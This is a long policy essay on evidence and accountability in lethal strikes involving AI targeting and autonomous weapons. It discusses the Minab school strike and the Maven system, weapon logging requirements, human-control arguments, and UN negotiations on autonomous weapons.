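These records are more useful to an investigator than a log of the missile's flight, which would show that the missile worked perfectly and hit the place people had chosen. The 2019 note shows that someone inside the American military knew about the change seven years before the strike. The alerts bear on what the targeting staff had reason to know. If the platform stored who saw each alert and who dismissed it, investigators could name the people involved and ask them why they went ahead. Outdated intelligence is harder to put down to bad luck if someone had been warned on screen that it was outdated.

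### Whether the software chose the school

In the days after the strike, many people blamed AI. The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said Maven had helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. According to The Decoder, Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

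Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, and calls the early speculation about AI wrong. But according to Erfan's summary, Bloomberg's September investigation cites officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review who listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts.

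Both could be right. People made the mistake in the database years before Maven proposed anything, and Maven may simply have passed it on. But software that suggests targets quickly can leave people too little time to catch old mistakes. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compare one target with recent satellite images. Checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 21 analysts working 24 hours without a break. An office that has lost staff may approve most of them without checking.

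The unnamed sources may also have their own reasons for emphasising one cause. People who bought or ran the software might prefer to blame an old database, while officers who approved the target might prefer to blame the software. Investigators with the system's records could test these explanations by checking whether Maven had put the school on its list, which entry it had used, how old that entry's images were, and how many seconds passed between the suggestion and a person's approval. An approval given within eleven seconds would have been close to a formality. No outsider appears to have seen such records, and it is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the school at all.

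### What happened to the findings

An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that analysts completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, and that these indicated the United States was responsible. In March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation, and investigators planned to interview everyone from the planners to the crews who fired.

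The third stage of the usual assessment is a full review of satellite images and other intelligence, normally by the Defense Intelligence Agency. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered it by early July. One of them said it could have gone ahead alongside the investigation. An American official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace this review and that the two could not run together. The official also said that an independent body from outside Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had to do the work.

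That body gave its findings to Central Command in April. This weakens the claim to independence, because Central Command had carried out the strike and could now decide who saw the findings. CNN's sources said that it had let only a handful of officers see what the interviews revealed, although commanders still bombing Iran could have used the information to avoid another mistake. The official blamed the delay on the need to look further into failures that went back years. That may explain why a final report took months, but not why other commanders could not read the interviews.

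On 19 May the head of Central Command said that the investigation was "coming to an end". Lawmakers demanded its findings on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali's Reuters article *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Three days later a Defense Department official told CNN that the investigation was still going on. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg story of 15 October that the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months. According to Bloomberg, advisers to Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had told staff that it would not be published until after the congressional elections on 3 November at the earliest. The Pentagon appears not to have released it by early December.

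Almost everything the public knows about the causes came from analysts, planners and officials who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously, about the 2019 note, the ignored alerts and the restricted interviews. None of the leaks appears to have included the targeting system's records. If the system had attacked the school without anyone's approval, fewer people would have had information to leak.

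### A strike whose software stayed secret

Investigators must know that a machine was involved before they can ask for its records. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. A helicopter attack killed two of them, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right arm of the third, a man named Barakat.

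In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an article produced with the civilian casualty monitor Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that image-recognition software spotted the vehicle after the military's human observers had missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The software came from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for using AI to analyse images and video.

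The software's role became public only years later. By then Barakat had told his story to the American broadcaster NPR, the military had rejected his claim, and the Pentagon had opened a second review after NPR investigated. The Pentagon never released the results. Barakat could describe the coffee and pumpkin seeds the three men had bought on the road, but he could not have known that software had detected the car. NPR's reporters therefore had no particular reason to ask what label the software had given the car, how often it misclassified farm vehicles as military ones, or whether the commander knew that no person had spotted the car first.

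Shabibi also reports new research showing that the American military used many such systems years earlier than the public knew. The military may have rejected other families' claims, as it did Barakat's, before anyone outside it knew which records to request.

### Which conditions failed

The table applies the five conditions for a useful record to these cases.

| Case | Made | Survived | Independent access | Readable | Answers a legal question |
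|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Code and maps, but no decision log reported | Yes, in wreckage | No, Ukraine holds it | Yes, unencrypted | Partly: the kind of target, but not why the drone crashed or who launched it |
| Bakhmut, about 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Nothing public to judge |
| Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Only wreckage is known | The UN panel had no log that it described | Unknown | No, even the mode of attack is in dispute |
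| Minab, 2026 | Yes, in several systems | Apparently | No, the Pentagon holds it | Probably, by its own staff | Probably, on what staff had reason to know |
| Barisha, 2019 | At least a detection | Unknown | No | Unknown | Nothing public to judge |

Independent access is missing in every case in the table. Better recorders would have helped in Zaporizhzhia and Libya, but done little for the families in Minab, where the records seem to exist already and the people who hold them have decided not to publish them.

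Among these cases, outsiders learned what was in a weapon's software only at Zaporizhzhia, where the attackers had lost control of the weapon. The paramedic's phone at Rafah and the crash data in the Florida lawsuit also came to light because somebody found a device that the other side had not secured. Russia could easily prevent this from happening again by encrypting the computer's memory or having it erase itself after launch. It also has a sound military reason to do so, since an enemy who can read the target list knows what to hide.

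## What the comparison implies for requiring a human to take each lethal decision

The people who hold a weapon's records can often keep them secret, and encryption will make that easier. Requiring a human to take each lethal decision would be one way around this problem, because investigators would always have somebody to question. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told a UN meeting in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. This could be read as a claim about evidence, that a person must decide because investigators can fully explain only a person's decision.

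The claim is false on that reading. In Tempe, investigators worked out how Uber's software had labelled Elaine Herzberg at each stage of her last six seconds. At Stockwell, the officers who fired were alive and gave evidence, and the jury still rejected part of what one of them said. But it doesn't follow that machines should decide because their decisions leave better evidence. Both arguments conflate whether anything records a killing with whether a person or a machine decides on it, and a state can make those choices separately.

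### Four ways to guard a fence

An army can guard the camp fence with a sentry, with or without a camera, or with an autonomous gun, with or without a log. For each option, the table lists where investigators would look for evidence after the man with the rake is killed.

| Arrangement | What happened | Why this man | Whether an honest mistake excuses anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, no camera | Scene, body, any witnesses, the sentry's account | The sentry's account | The sentry's account, with little to check it against |
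| Sentry with a camera | The same, plus video | The sentry's account, checked against the video | The sentry's account, checked against the video |
| Gun, no log | Scene, body, any witnesses | Tests on the software, without the pictures it processed | Questions to the people who built, approved and switched on the gun |
| Gun with a log | The same, plus sensor data | Scores, thresholds, replay and counterfactual tests | The same questions, with the log as a starting point |

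Giving a human sentry a camera would help investigators a lot, and he would still decide whether to fire. If he says that the man he shot raised something to his shoulder, the video can contradict him. An autonomous gun's video is therefore an argument for using cameras rather than for letting the gun decide when to fire.

The autonomous gun's advantage is that investigators can rerun its decision. An army could fit a sentry's rifle sight with software that labels people but cannot fire, and investigators could then rerun the labelling. But that would explain the shooting only if the sentry had relied on the label.

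In an AI-assisted strike, software suggests a target and a person approves it. In principle, this leaves the fullest evidence, because investigators can replay the software's suggestion and question the person who accepted it. But someone who approved a target within seconds can tell them little except that the screen showed the word "armed". Requiring a human decision would therefore produce useful testimony only if the rule also gave the person enough time and information to make a real decision.

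The sentry can give investigators some evidence that no log contains. Only he can say what he believed, and they can check his answer against what he told his friends that night. Years later he may admit that he lied. But an officer who wants intruders dead can tell a sentry to shoot anyone who comes near without leaving a record. To get the same result from the gun, the officer would have to lower its firing threshold, and a good log would show who did that and when.

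An autonomous gun without a log is the worst arrangement for investigators, because they have neither a shooter to question nor data from the moment of firing. If they obtain the software, they can restage the scene, but they have to guess at the light, the angle and the way the man held the rake. They may not even be able to establish that the weapon attacked without a human decision, as the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya shows.

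Using a sentry in this comparison also favours the human side. In war, the alternative to an autonomous drone may be a mortar crew some kilometres away, firing at a map reference. If their shell kills a farmer, they can say who gave them the coordinates but not whether the farmer looked armed, because they never saw him. Investigators would learn more about his death from a drone that saved its last pictures. A human-decision requirement would still allow the mortar, because a person decided to fire, although perhaps nobody decided to kill the farmer. Supporters of the requirement can reply that somebody at least chose to fire at that place and time, and can explain why.

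### How poor access can cancel a richer log

A record helps investigators only if it survives, reaches someone independent, and answers their question. Multiplying the chances of these three steps gives the overall chance of an answer, provided each chance assumes the earlier steps succeeded. In the invented numbers below, the question is why the sentry or the gun fired at this man.

| Record | Survives | Reaches an independent investigator | Settles the question | Overall |
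|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry's camera | 90% | 60% | 50% | 27% |
| Gun's log, with the same access | 90% | 60% | 80% | 43% |
| Gun's log, with poor access | 90% | 30% | 80% | 22% |

If investigators get logs as often as camera footage, the log is much more likely to settle the question. If the army hands over logs only half as often as footage, the log is less likely to settle it. With these figures, the two are equal when investigators get the log 37.5% of the time. At the lower rate of access, even a log that always settled the question would only match the camera's overall chance of 27%, so doubling access would help more than perfecting the log.

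Armies have more reason to withhold logs than ordinary video, because logs reveal what can evade the gun and video mostly does not. Video may also come from a traffic camera or a bystander's phone, which the army does not control. But an army that hides its logs may hide its helmet footage too. If both reached investigators only 30% of the time, they would still get an answer more often from the log, but only in about 22% of cases, compared with 14% for the camera.

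The sentry's own account narrows the difference further. If it settles the question in 15% of the cases where the camera does not, the camera and the account together settle it in 38% of cases, against 43% for a log with the same access. The log would almost never settle whether a mistake was honest, so the sentry with a camera would do better on that question.

The multiplication leaves out the danger that what a record shows may affect whether the army releases it. If 30 of 100 killings were unlawful and the army released 60 logs, all from lawful killings, investigators could read every log they received and find nothing wrong. They would learn more from 20 logs they had picked themselves from all 100.

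### Reasons for human judgment that do not depend on evidence

A person might need to take each lethal decision even if logs were perfect and always public. Human Rights Watch argues that, in policing, software cannot read tone of voice or facial expressions well enough to know whether a threat is real, judge how much force is proportionate, or talk someone out of violence. It also argues that people may not know how to behave in front of a machine. The man at the fence might drop his rake if a sentry shouted at him, but he would not know how to surrender to a gun on a mast, and his panic might even raise his score. If Human Rights Watch is right, killing him would be unlawful even if the log were perfect.

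Part of this argument is a forecast that software is unlikely ever to interpret people as well as people do, and better software could prove Human Rights Watch wrong. The psychological experiments also give little reason to assume that a frightened sentry interprets people well. But Human Rights Watch says that even a machine with perfect judgment would violate human dignity, because it cannot understand the value of the life it ends and reduces its target to data.

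Anyone who accepts the dignity argument has to explain why it does not also rule out mortars. The mortar crew did not consider the farmer's life either, and the law of war allows mortars. The argument is more convincing in policing, where the law already requires officers to assess the individual in front of them. As Human Rights Watch reports its positions, the UN Human Rights Committee is also stricter about policing. It says that states must never use fully autonomous weapons to police assemblies, but that they may put autonomous weapons in general into operation only if they have established that their use conforms with the right to life.

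A log with replays might provide much of the explanation Brehm wants for each targeting decision. It would not meet Brehm's separate demand for personal engagement in policing, which concerns how the state treats the person it is about to kill.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that the usual way of holding commanders liable fails for autonomous weapons. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and did not prevent or punish it. But a robot cannot have the state of mind that a crime requires, so there is no crime for the commander to answer for. Even if it could, the commander may lack the technical knowledge to foresee the act or the time to stop it.

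This leaves direct charges against people who misused the weapon on purpose, which Human Rights Watch expects to be rare. Heller's case against a programmer who knew of the defect needs proof of that knowledge. Any charge of recklessness against a commander who launched the weapon despite a bad test result needs proof that the commander knew of the result. Good testing records would therefore close part of the gap that Human Rights Watch describes, but they would not help where nobody knew of the problem.

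Civil lawsuits could uncover such records, as the Florida case against Tesla did. *Mind the Gap* explains that victims of American weapons mostly cannot sue. American law protects the military from lawsuits over wartime combat and over acts in foreign countries, and it protects manufacturers that built a weapon to the government's specifications without deceiving it. Some writers have proposed paying victims of autonomous technology without requiring proof of fault. Human Rights Watch objects that this would neither punish anyone nor deter the next killing. If victims did not have to prove fault, there would also be one less reason to examine the machine's records.

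Requiring a human to take each lethal decision would not necessarily lead to the right defendant. An army could blame the soldier who approved a hundred targets in an hour and not the officers who set the pace, much as prosecutors in Tempe charged only the safety driver. Human Rights Watch's proposal is less prone to this problem. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and require meaningful human control over the rest. That control would include operators who understand the system and limits on area, time and targets, so the people who set those limits would also be accountable.

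### Rules that deal with the evidence directly

A state concerned mainly with investigations could make logging a condition of using autonomous weapons and refuse to approve any that cannot do it, just as countries can refuse to approve certain cars without a recorder. The rule would have to list everything needed to replay the weapon's decision, because an army could otherwise comply with a file containing only a label and a confidence score, such as "armed, 0.81".

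A logging requirement would also have to cover equipment other than the weapon. In September 2026, government experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons that covers weapons and other components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that one sensor in a network may spot a target, another may confirm it and a third device may attack it, and that these roles can change from one attack to the next. If only the drone that exploded had to keep a log, investigators might learn that it received a set of coordinates but not why.

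The military drawbacks would be considerable. A drone that cannot transmit its log because of jamming would need a memory that survives the explosion, and the enemy might find that memory first. Encrypting it and giving the key to an outside body would reduce the risk, though armies would have to trust that body. Without such measures, a strict rule would ground many of the drones for which armies most want autonomy.

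Logging achieves little if nobody reads the logs. Heyns's proposal to review the recordings after every lethal use would deal with that, but it would take many reviewers in a large war. If an army made 1,000 attacks a day and each review took four hours, it would need 500 reviewers working eight-hour days. Fewer would be needed if outsiders reviewed only a random sample of attacks, plus every attack that reportedly killed a civilian.

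Sampling suits software because every copy of a program has the same faults. If the software misidentified its target in 5% of attacks, a random sample of 20 attacks would include at least one such mistake 64% of the time, and a sample of 100 would do so more than 99% of the time. Finding one would give investigators a reason to test every weapon with that software. But the list of attacks being sampled might be incomplete, so the reviewers would need an independent count of the weapons fired. They would also have to recognise a mistake, which they might not be able to do from the log alone.

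European human rights law offers a third approach, which puts a secretive state at a disadvantage in court instead of banning secrecy. Agit Salman, a Turkish taxi driver, died in police custody in 1992, within about a day of his arrest. His body had bruises and a broken breastbone, which the government attributed to an attempt to revive him after a heart attack. In *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that when the authorities alone know most of what happened, as with a death in custody, strong presumptions arise against them, and the state has to provide a satisfactory and convincing explanation. Turkey could not, and the court found it responsible for the death.

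In *Akkum and Others v. Turkey* (2005), the court applied the same reasoning to people found dead in an area that only the authorities controlled. The fence of a military camp would probably qualify. The family would have to show that the man died there, and the army would have to explain why. If the army had switched off or lost the log, the missing record would count against it, so a cautious government would have a reason to keep good logs even if no treaty required them.

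But the rule makes the state responsible without identifying the person who set the threshold, and a judgment can take many years. A government could also offer a partial log as its explanation, and judges might need their own experts to see what was missing. The biggest limit is that the rule binds only members of the Council of Europe. Russia left the Convention in September 2022, before its drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, and the United States never joined, so the court could not apply the rule to that attack or the one on the Minab school.

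### What the UN texts and American policy require

Governments have mostly negotiated about autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its expert group decides by consensus, so one state can block a text. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and said states should limit the types of target, the area, the length of the operation and the number of attacks. These limits apply to a whole mission, so a single officer's decision could cover many deaths.

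The draft also required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that might have broken the law of war. An army could meet this requirement by investigating itself, and only when it suspected a violation. The draft did not mention logs. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes consultations in January 2026 at which some participants complained that earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared.

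The language had returned by July, when the new draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wanted states to keep that text, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and limit the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The use of other objects can change, so a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the time a weapon hits it. These limits would also make investigations easier, because a burnt-out tank can still be recognised as a tank, but a body seldom shows what the person was about to do.

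At the group's last session, Mexico's delegate called predictability, explainability and traceability the foundations of human control and accountability, according to a United Nations transcript. *The Washington Post* reported that the United States and Russia then forced the removal of several safeguards from the text. According to two summaries of that report, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) and Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), the deletions included requirements that weapons work in a "predictable and reliable" way and that people review targets selected by AI. The review requirement would have come fairly close to requiring a human decision, and it would have given investigators somebody to question.

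A fuller summary from China's state news agency, Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, describes a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off, where the United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers and smaller delegations could not keep up. Tan does not list traceability among the deletions, although the July draft had included it alongside predictability and reliability. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a later preparatory meeting, the chair's summary of the adopted text doesn't mention traceability either. He described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which would help a commander before an attack more than an investigator afterwards.

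The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Turkey made two statements that day that limit how much the report could help investigators. According to the UN transcript, Turkey said it did not understand the references to control as requiring "constant direct human control". It also said that nothing in the report obliged states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, so outside investigators might not get the software needed for a replay.

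The chair explained when people count as having chosen a "specific group of targets". If officers pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a specific group, and a weapon sent against it apparently does not fit the description of a lethal autonomous weapon. If they name only a category, such as tanks, and the software finds the tanks, the weapon does fit. Someone investigating an attack on a formation would therefore find a person who chose the group, but perhaps nobody who chose the vehicle that the weapon hit.

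Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Those negotiations did not begin. At the convention's Review Conference in November, most states initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" or a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". On 21 November, after overnight concessions, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that talks will continue until 2028.

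Russia had told the September preparatory meeting that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control. American policy already takes a similar approach. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Tan reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and that by late September the government had not published a new version.

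National policies largely avoid promising predictability, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The 2023 directive does require AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, which include traceability. Under those principles, the Pentagon's own personnel should understand how a system works, and its methods and data sources should be open to audit. That could help an American officer investigating a strike, but it does not entitle a victim's family to see anything.
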